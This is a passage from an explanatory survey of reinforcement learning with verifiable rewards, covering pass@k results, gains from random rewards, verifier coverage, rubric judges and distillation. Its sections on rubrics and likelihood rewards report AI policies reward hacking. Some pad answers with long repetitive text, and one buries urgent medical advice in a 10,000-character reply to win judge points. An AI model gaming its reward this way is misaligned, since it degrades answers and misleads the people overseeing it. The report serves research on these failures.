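| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses exceeded gains in every model tested, but both were small next to the number of questions the models could solve both before and after training. A question that a model very rarely solves can also move from one category to another by luck. Chance could easily explain the difference between 16 gains and 23 losses, but not the difference between 48 and 175.

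Large improvements in reliability can occur entirely within the first column. On one graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, yet the untrained and trained models both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for easier problems. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training. The untrained model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each.

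If RLVR mostly concentrates probability on responses the model can already write, a better way of sampling from the model before RLVR should achieve much the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tested this by raising the probability of each complete response to a power and rescaling. With a power of 4, for example, two responses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 get 0.84 and 0.16. The method needs extra computation for every answer but no further training or verifier. In a single attempt, it nearly matched GRPO on the kind of problem used in GRPO's training, and sometimes beat it on other kinds.

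### Can training reach further?

In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* that earlier training runs had been too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on varied tasks, and reported that it found strategies the starting model could not find even with extensive sampling. To keep the model exploring, they periodically replaced the reference model it had to stay close to.

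Several of the same researchers worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, which includes two ProRL models. Its results support part of the claim. Of the 48 questions that the second ProRL model gained, 39 were outside mathematics, and on three kinds of puzzle the first ProRL model stayed ahead of the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. But training also left some questions unsolved that the starting model could solve. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% of questions in one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved 40% and the trained model 30%. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* also reports that ProRL's improvement stalled or even reversed after thousands of training steps.

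Clearer evidence of new ability comes from artificial tasks, where researchers control what the model has seen. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies. After training in stages, a model learned to solve one family completely.

Sharpening old abilities is also harder to distinguish from adding new ones when a problem takes many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chances of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time completes the whole chain about once in 70,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is 0.4%. If training raises per-step accuracy to 95%, the model completes the chain 7.7% of the time and its pass@256 is practically 100%. Training can therefore make a problem solvable in practice just by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

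This may help explain why training can make a model able to solve some problems and unable to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of these during training, but it stopped being able to solve a larger number of other problems. Updates on the hardest problems raised pass@256, while updates on easier ones could lower it. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the model should mainly lose problems that it rarely solved before training. In the paper's simplified model of training, the policy can settle on a wrong approach before it has sampled a right one.

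GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the model never solves. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that success depends on whether the starting model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. One way around this is to use solutions from a teacher model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RLVR lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points, but pass@256 rose by 9.8 points when a teacher model supplied solutions to a few problems near the limit of each model's ability before RLVR. The verifier could then reinforce methods that the model would rarely or never have sampled on its own.

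There is little evidence from larger models. *LUMOS* (2026) compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning at 7 and 32 billion parameters and found that RLVR's advantage was much smaller at 32 billion. The paper interprets this as a shift from building reasoning ability to sampling more efficiently. None of these comparisons covers the largest commercial models, whose developers rarely release the versions from before reinforcement learning. The 2025 finding that training narrows what a model can solve therefore applies to particular models and training methods and does not establish a limit on what rewards can teach.

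### Is the reasoning behind a right answer sound?

Pass@k also counts lucky answers, and this weakness grows with k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average, so its pass@1024 would be about 64% and its pass@8192 nearly 100%. Language models do not guess evenly, but a model that gives varied wrong answers is more likely to hit the right one by luck than a model that repeats the same mistake.

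*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought (its written reasoning) are correct. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. A separate 8-billion-parameter language model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers manually checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems.

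The starting model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better test because it took place after the starting model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and another older competition set, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues (2026) extend the claim to programming in the final version of the paper.

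Yue and colleagues also worried about lucky guesses, so they checked some responses by hand. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small and come from smaller models, but they show that many of the starting model's rare successes came from sound reasoning. This does not contradict Wen and colleagues' finding that the starting model often reaches right answers through flawed reasoning, because a model can produce one sound solution among many flawed ones.

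Why would a reward for the answer alone improve the reasoning? Wen and colleagues offer a short proof. Let α be the probability that a response with sound reasoning has the right answer, β the same probability for flawed reasoning, and q the share of responses whose reasoning is sound. With large groups, GRPO's average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −q(α − β) / σ

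where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, sound reasoning has a positive advantage on average and flawed reasoning a negative one. For example, with α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the advantages are +1.00 and −0.43. The proof depends on the assumption that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence. They acknowledge that it can fail when a habit from pre-training happens to produce right answers.

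A response from Yue and colleagues' study shows what the assumption covers. The AIME problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. Solving it requires adding 195 + 367 + 562 + 900, which gives 2,024, and then subtracting 437 + 2 × 234, which is 905. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 1,924 and 805. Both numbers are 100 too low, so their difference, 1,119, is still right, and so is the final answer, 73. Yue and colleagues selected this response by hand as an example of correct reasoning, so even a human check can miss such errors.

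GRPO would reinforce both slips here, as with the two mistakes that cancelled out in the sum of primes. But such slips usually lead to wrong answers, so training discourages them on average, as expected from the proof.

The average hides a different kind of flaw. Suppose that 20% of the responses to a problem contain a full derivation and are always right. Another 40% check a few small cases and assume that the pattern continues, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. The remaining 40% are muddled and right 10% of the time. Flawed reasoning as a whole is then right half the time, so the assumption holds easily. The advantages are:

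| Kind of reasoning | Share of responses | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivation | 20% | 100% | +0.82 |
| Assumed pattern | 40% | 90% | +0.61 |
| Muddled | 40% | 10% | −1.02 |

Flawed reasoning has an average advantage of −0.20, but training still reinforces the assumed pattern, which starts out twice as common as the derivation. Once the muddled responses have disappeared, training slightly favors the derivation, but most groups then contain only right answers, and the model learns nothing from them. If the pattern held on every training problem, both approaches would always earn the same reward. To distinguish them, a verifier would have to grade the argument itself, as some do for written proofs.

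Wen and colleagues' training run is consistent with this. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose slowly from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. Their measurements depend on a fallible judge. If that judge is more lenient towards the trained model's style of writing, the true difference is smaller than the measured one.

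### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards can raise a model's accuracy, even though they carry no information about which answers are right. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards, gained 21.4 points in accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the gain for this model, but found that random rewards did little for a Llama model and eventually harmed it.

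Updates from random rewards should cancel out on average. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from them to clipping, the safeguard that limits how far one batch of responses can move a token's probability. Suppose the limits are 20% up and 20% down. For a token with a probability of 0.02, clipping blocks upward pushes beyond 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping blocks only downward pushes. Random updates therefore tend to reinforce what the model already does often.

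One such habit in Qwen is reasoning in code. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by Lambert, one of the researchers, reports that spurious rewards increased the share of responses that do this from about 65% to over 90%. In these models, reasoning in code correlated with higher accuracy on MATH-500. The same mechanism would not improve a model whose common habits do not help.

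Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test questions during pre-training. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen reproduced the rest word for word for 54.60% of problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly, while Llama answered 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, neither model reproduced any of the endings. These results are hard to explain unless Qwen had seen the test questions.

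They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. True rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. True rewards also let the model solve problems that the starting model could not. Wu, Zhang and colleagues concluded that random rewards had mainly helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the same hypothesis.

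*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) disputes both accounts. It finds that clipping makes a model's outputs less varied, but that reduced variety alone does not improve accuracy. It proposes instead that the effect of random rewards depends on how strong the model is. A model that is usually right produces few wrong responses for random rewards to reinforce, so they do it less harm, and it can benefit from them even on problems it has not memorized.

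Newer experiments suggest that none of these explanations is sufficient. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems to test snapshots of the open model OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its initial training. A snapshot from the end of pre-training gained 79.5 points on average from true rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. The next snapshot, which had seen a small amount of additional text selected for quality and relevance to such tasks, gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards, and four of its eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. Memorized test answers cannot explain a gain on newly generated problems, although the additional text may have made this type of problem familiar.

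To test the explanation based on model strength, Mao and colleagues trained both snapshots on the same responses with the same random rewards, so the number of wrong responses rewarded by chance was identical. When trained on the later snapshot's responses, the later snapshot gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. When trained on the earlier snapshot's responses, they gained 4.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. The gains must therefore depend on something about the model being trained, as well as on the quality of the responses.

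In another experiment, Mao and colleagues kept the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning, but replaced the math problem with random tokens. The best of 32 runs still raised accuracy on real test problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run rose above 23%. The model cannot have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions, so training probably made it more likely to use skills it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers, and suggest measuring pass@k to find out.

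These gains are erratic. Across twelve snapshots from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points for only three. The best runs are also less useful than they look, because a developer needs correct answers to identify them.

Some of the reported gains may come from low starting scores. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat format sharply lowered the untrained Qwen models' accuracy on MATH-500. Much of the apparent improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B disappeared when they compared it with the untrained model without that format, even with true rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several papers on RLVR, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least outscore the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

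For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the verifier's verdicts account for perhaps 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained with true rewards, since random rewards produced the rest. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of training may improve the same problems. On the newly generated arithmetic, random rewards brought no reliable gain, so the improvement from true rewards did depend on the verdicts being right.

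## Which tasks can be verified, and what is tried for the rest?

Arithmetic problems come with a ground truth that a program can compare with a response, but many of the tasks that people give to language models do not. A verifier's coverage is the range of tasks, answer forms and qualities that it can judge. It can run out in five ways:

| What is missing | Example task | What a program can still check |
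|---|---|---|
| A reference answer | Write a short story from a one-line prompt | Length and format |
| A single right answer | Explain why ice floats | Whether the explanation matches one stored wording |
| A check on every quality that matters | Write a job application of under 200 words that mentions two skills | The word count and the two skills, but not whether the letter is persuasive |
| A check that can confirm success | Write a program when only a few sample tests exist | Whether the program fails a sample test |
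| A quick and cheap result | Choose a treatment that lengthens patients' lives | Nothing for several years |

One task can run into several of these limits. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a single mark of right or wrong is too coarse for many instructions, because they contain several requirements and a response may meet only some of them. Researchers have tried to cover more tasks by changing the task, the reward or the training update. Each approach still needs a ground truth, which is usually weaker than an answer key for arithmetic.

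### Turning questions into multiple choice

If a question's right answer can be worded in many ways, a developer can make the question multiple choice, so that the verifier only has to compare two letters. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a project, Nemotron-CrossThink, that does this with questions on law, physics and social science from the web.

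In a multiple-choice question, the ground truth is the option marked as right. The model only has to recognize the answer rather than produce it, and it can also guess. With four options, a group of eight random guesses contains at least one right answer 90% of the time, and rewarding these lucky guesses adds noise to the training updates. The format also doesn't help with tasks like writing a short story, which have no right option to list.

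### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Another approach keeps the free-form question and doesn't judge the model's answer at all. In VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the model reads a question x and writes its reasoning z. The software then appends the reference answer y* and computes the probability that the model gives to it. This probability is the reward:

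R = π(y* | x, z)

Suppose the reference answer is 6. After reasoning that correctly leaves 6 apples, the model might give "6" a probability of 0.9. After reasoning that ends with 7 apples, it might give "6" a probability of only 0.05. VeriFree uses these probabilities as the rewards. Under ordinary RLVR with an exact string comparison, the model would write its own answer after the correct reasoning and receive a reward of 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree removes the randomness of sampling the final answer. The averages match only if exactly one string counts as correct.

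The update also makes the reference answer more likely, in proportion to the reward. Some related methods raise its probability by the same amount whether the reasoning is good or bad. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches a model to write the reference answer "6" even after concluding that there are 7 apples.

In the main VeriFree experiment, Qwen3 models were trained on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, either with VeriFree or with a reward from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subject categories, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the verifier. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the verifier. VeriFree therefore did about as well as a small verifier model, without the need to run one.

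The ground truth is now one exact wording of the answer, so reasoning that leads to 1.6 instead of 8/5 receives little reward. Gupta and Joshi describe this as trading the false positives of model verifiers for the false negatives of exact matching. Adding equivalent wordings to a mathematics training set helped only slightly. Zhou and colleagues also restricted their training data to answers of fewer than seven tokens, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities and shrinks with every token.

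Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replaced the product with an average over the tokens of the reference answer:

r = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.0063 and their average is 0.54. Raising the first probability to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the average only to 0.55. Averaging therefore reduces the penalty when the reference answer uses a synonym for the model's word, but it also reduces the penalty for real errors. If a twelve-token answer depends on the word "not", that word contributes only a twelfth of the reward.

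Some answers are easy to guess from the question alone, so Yu and colleagues subtract the score r′ that the reference answer gets without any reasoning:

reward = r − r′, or 0 if this is negative

Training Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics, with average probability as the reward, raised its average on four general benchmarks from 44.9% to 56.1%. A rule-based checker on the same questions reached 54.7%. This gap is small, but the rewards differed more in how well they ranked right responses above wrong ones, as labelled by people for 50 general questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the rule-based checker scored 0.61, a trained verifier model 0.69 and the average probability about 0.90.

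These methods work less well on long answers. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, so the VeriFree reward is practically zero whatever the reasoning. The logarithm of that probability is −22.3, which still changes noticeably when the reasoning improves. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared such rewards on short mathematical answers and on long ones, including written proofs, and found that only the log-probability worked in every setting.

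Using log-probability as the reward makes it possible to train on long answers, but in these experiments it did no better on them than supervised fine-tuning without any reasoning. The models' reasoning shrank until little was left, and forcing them to keep it lowered performance.

The reference answer also protects these rewards from manipulation, because the policy cannot choose the text whose probability counts. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment without that protection. The verifier checked only whether a response obeyed the instructions' constraints, so the researchers tried to encourage quality by giving passing responses a bonus for being probable under a reference model. The policy learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the quality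 score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A language model acts as the judge and marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or not met (s = 0). The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met:

R = Σ wᵢ sᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If a parent asks about a baby's fever, a rubric might give the answer 5 points for stating when to seek emergency care, 3 for asking the baby's age and 2 for mentioning fluids. A response that only asks the age and mentions fluids earns 5 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.5. The criteria and the judge's reading of them serve as the ground truth, so this reward again depends on somebody's opinion about what makes a good answer.

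Training with rubrics can improve a model's open-ended work. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics for writing, dialogue, medicine and science, with a separate policy for each domain. The score on one writing benchmark rose from 49.2 to 64.6, and the average over seven benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 45.6. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses raised the average to 45.0, so most of the average gain did not require reinforcement learning. The medical results also showed a problem that the usual score does not capture.

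### A bad judge or a bad rubric?

A judge can misapply a sound rubric, or correctly apply a rubric that rewards the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these errors using a panel of three stronger models from different companies. If the panel and the training judge grade the same response differently with the same rubric, that suggests the judge made an error. If strong models using the rubric prefer a different response from strong models judging without it, the rubric is the more likely cause.

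Mahmoud and colleagues measured the judge's errors by taking the criteria that the policy had learned to satisfy since the last measurement and calculating the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

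In 36% of the errors, the judge accepted a response that covered only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the response implied but never stated. In the rest, the response was on a related topic but missed the precise point. The strong judge made these kinds of error about a seventh as often.

Using a better judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. Gupta and Joshi report that judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made responses more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

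Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics left important failures out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for missing the crucial decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. The paper compared scores on the usual medical rubrics with scores on criteria that physicians had written and that played no part in training:

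| Qwen3-4B | Usual rubrics | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The policy trained on a weighted sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters. The answer met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

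The incentive to name concrete items without analysing them was visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers. Adding one such item raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

In the last row of the table, a group of related criteria earns points only if the response meets all of them and avoids a listed failure, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss, so the weighted sum explains part of the problem. But even the best version scored far below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria.

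No judge in these comparisons is neutral. Even the physicians' criteria were applied by a language model. In science, two models compared answers without a rubric, and one chose the untrained policy's answer in 1% of pairs while the other chose it in 90%. In writing, both chose the trained policy's answers far more often. The evidence against rubric rewards is therefore strongest in medicine, where a single decision can matter more than everything else in the answer.

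### Grading whole proofs

A written proof usually has no final answer to compare with a reference, and many different proofs can be right. Lean can check a proof only after someone has translated it into Lean's formal language. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a language model to grade proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The model gave a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fundamental flaw.

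At first, human experts provided the ground truth by grading a set of proofs, and the grader earned a reward for matching their grades. But the grader could give the right grade and invent flaws to justify it, so the researchers added a second check on whether the listed flaws were real. They then used the grader to reward a model that wrote proofs, and also rewarded that model for assessing its own work accurately.

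The resulting system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Using a lot of computation per problem, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Unlike an answer checker, this kind of grader can penalize a solution that assumes a pattern without proving it or reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out. But it lacks the certainty of a proof assistant, and the model being trained might learn to exploit its errors. As the proofs became harder to grade, the researchers also used repeated automatic checks to label new ones, so later grades depended less directly on experts.

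### Tasks with a built-in answer

Developers can also build a task around a fact they already know. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards in *From RLVR to RLSVR*. Their example is a party game in which five copies of a model summarize the same report. One copy, the spy, receives a version with 20% of the text hidden. All five then read the summaries and vote on who the spy is. The software chose the spy, so it can check each vote.

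The voters earn a reward for identifying the spy, and the writers earn one for avoiding suspicion. In the simplest version of the writers' formula, the spy loses the difference between its votes and the other writers' average, and the others split that amount equally. Each of the others also loses a point for every vote above their average, or gains a point for every vote below it. Suppose there are five writers, and the spy gets three votes and one other writer gets two. The others then average 0.5 votes, so the spy's reward is −2.5, the wrongly suspected writer gets −0.875, and the remaining three get +1.125 each, which adds up to zero.

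Only the voters' reward is verifiable in the strict sense. The writers' reward depends on votes that may be wrong, and Wang and colleagues label it non-verifiable in their outline of the algorithm. The method therefore relies on worse summaries attracting more votes. In 100 games of summarizing and creative writing, writers who received more votes tended to have outputs that GPT-4o ranked lower. A weakness that all five writers share would not help anyone find the spy, so the game does little to correct it.

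The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on summarizing and creative writing. GPT-4o preferred the game-trained model's summaries of government reports to the untrained model's in 74.6% of comparisons. Ten doctoral students who ranked stories without knowing their source preferred the game-trained model's in 80% of cases. The game-trained model also roughly equalled a model trained on rubrics with GPT-4o as the judge, winning 48.9% of story comparisons against it, and saved about $900 in judging costs.

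Verifiable computer-use tasks can be built more directly. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes automatically built tasks with a starting state, a finished state and a program that must return 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Writing such tasks by hand is laborious because the instruction, the starting state and the check all have to agree. A check can pass this test and still be wrong. If the task is to rename a file, a program that checks only for the new name returns the right value for both states, but it also returns 1 for an empty file with that name. A separate stage therefore tests whether the check matches the instruction.

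### Learning only from confirmed failures

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably a few public tests judge programs written by Qwen3-4B. Every program that failed a public test was wrong, because a correct program must pass them all. Of the programs that passed all the public tests, 20.7% were wrong on the CodeContests benchmark and 64.5% on TACO. On logic puzzles, 73% of the answers that passed a check of format and basic constraints were wrong.

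Their method, NOPO, therefore gives no direct reward to responses that pass. It only makes failed responses less likely, with the loss

L = (2/β) log(1 + (π(y) / π_ref(y))^β)

where π(y) is the policy's probability for the failed response, π_ref(y) is a reference model's, and β sets how sharply the push fades. With β = 1, the push has a strength of 1 when the two probabilities are equal and 0.18 once the policy's has fallen to a tenth of the reference model's. This keeps training from pushing forever against responses that the policy has already almost abandoned.

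Lowering the probability of failed responses doesn't show the model what to write instead, so NOPO multiplies the loss by the share of responses in the group that passed. If 4 of 16 passed, the factor is 0.25, and if none passed, the group has no effect. The ground truth is a list of confirmed failures, so the method has no direct evidence of success.

On CodeContests, the results for Qwen3-4B depended strongly on the number of attempts:

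| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO, which rewards every program that passes the public tests, did much better with one attempt but fell below the untrained model with 512. NOPO hardly improved the first attempt but solved many more problems when given hundreds of attempts. Those extra solutions are useful only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. The benchmark's hidden tests make this possible, but a user with only a few sample tests lacks the complete check it requires.

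NOPO also needs a check that catches many of the failures. When the model checked its own solutions to olympiad problems for errors, 95.8% of its rejections were correct, but it found only 12.5% of the wrong solutions. Training with NOPO raised pass@16 on these problems by just 1.6 points.

### Does training on checkable tasks carry over to others?

Limited coverage would matter less if practice on checkable problems also improved a model's stories and medical advice. Training does carry over between checkable subjects. The model that Yu and colleagues trained without mathematics questions rose from 63.0% to 78.0% on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a version of the spy game in which the players write and solve mathematics problems, and it gained 5.8 points on MMLU-Pro and 15 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These results suggest that the models learned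 something more general than the facts of one subject. But all of these tests have answer keys, so the results don't show whether such training improves stories or medical advice.

The same mathematics-trained model became worse at writing. GPT-4o preferred its stories to the untrained model's in 40.9% of comparisons, and its summaries in 42% to 46%. Models trained on summarizing improved at creative writing, and models trained on creative writing improved at summarizing. Wang and colleagues think this is because summaries and stories both require organization and coherence, while mathematics practice mainly strengthens symbolic and multi-step reasoning. The loss may not be typical of RLVR, because they tested one small model and its reward came from a game rather than an answer checker. However, it is consistent with the weakness at writing that DeepSeek found in R1-Zero.

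Transfer can fail even between similar tasks. Xu, He and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on CodeContests, using only the public tests, and tested it on three other programming benchmarks. Its average pass@16 was 23.3%, compared with 23.7% before training. NOPO raised it to 29.5%. The public tests accepted many wrong programs, so GRPO might have done better with a complete verifier. Using pass@16 also favors NOPO, which does best with many attempts.

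Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in June 2026 that a checkable task must also be easy to repeat many times. The R1-Zero run used about 5.3 million responses. If each attempt took a day, as a long software project or a laboratory experiment might, that many attempts would take more than 14 years, even with a thousand running at once. Later methods may need fewer attempts, and simulated environments like those in *UI-Mate* make some tasks easy to repeat. However, a simulation of a patient or a company provides ground truth only as reliable as the assumptions built into it.

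Skills learned on tasks that are quick to verify might also carry over to tasks that are slow to verify, which would weaken Patel's objection. The experiments above do not test this, since all their tasks finish within one response and none has an outcome that takes months to arrive.

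## What does distillation add to the verifier's signal?

Distillation can show the model what a better response would look like, which a verifier's mark of right or wrong does not. It trains one model, the student, to imitate another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The teacher's signal is much more detailed than the verifier's, but it reflects what the teacher would write, whether or not that is correct. Researchers have therefore tried to combine the teacher's detail with the verifier's check on correctness.

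### Copying solutions that passed a check

The simplest way to combine distillation with a verifier is to use the verifier as a filter. The teacher writes several solutions to each problem, the verifier removes those with wrong answers, and supervised fine-tuning trains the student on the rest. STaR did this with the model's own solutions. With a stronger teacher, the student can also learn from problems where all its own attempts fail.

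Guo and colleagues used this method to pass DeepSeek-R1's abilities on to smaller models. They collected about 600,000 reasoning solutions that had passed a check, added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and fine-tuned several open models on them. For comparison, they also trained one of these models, Qwen2.5-32B, directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. LiveCodeBench, the last column below, is a set of programming contest problems:

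| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Copying DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

On every benchmark, distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model worked better than training the smaller model with reinforcement learning, by 26 points on AIME. Distillation still depends on reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, acquired much of its own reasoning ability that way. Guo and colleagues concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take a stronger base model and more reinforcement learning.

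The filter passes the verifier's mistakes on to the student, which learns to imitate flawed solutions that happen to end in the right answer. A few solutions that exploit the verifier can be enough to teach the student to cheat.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes another weakness of copying, which is that the student trains only on texts the teacher wrote. If the student drops a minus sign that the teacher would never drop, it is in a situation its training did not cover, and each further mistake takes it farther from the texts it was trained on. The student can also pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

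### Letting the teacher grade each token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses. The teacher reads each one and computes, at every position, the probability it would have given to the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If S(a) is the student's probability for token a and T(a) the teacher's, the usual measure of the distance between them is the reverse KL divergence:

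KL(S‖T) = Σ S(a) log(S(a) / T(a))

It is called "reverse" because copying the teacher's texts minimizes the divergence in the other direction, with S and T exchanged. The direction matters when the student is too small to imitate everything. Suppose the teacher solves half of its geometry problems with algebra and half with a diagram. Copying heavily penalizes the student for leaving out either method. Reverse KL mainly penalizes it for writing things the teacher would not write, so the student can use algebra alone with little penalty.

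The same quantity can be read as a reward. When the student draws token a, its reward is

r(a) = log(T(a) / S(a))

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. The student gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.3, so its reward is log(0.3 / 0.6) = −0.69, using natural logarithms. The student gives the second 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.7, so its reward is log(0.7 / 0.4) = +0.56. Averaged over the student's draws, the reward is −0.19, which is the negative of the divergence. This average rises to zero when the two models agree. Lin and colleagues point out that the resulting update has the same form as in reinforcement learning, except that it gives every token its own reward and does not use the verifier.

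Thinking Machines give the example of a problem about how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, treated the problem as pure arithmetic and gave a wrong number. The teacher, which solves the problem, gave the lowest rewards to tokens that began the phrases that led the student to its mistake. It gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty because that answer followed predictably from the reasoning before it. GRPO would have penalized every token of the response equally.

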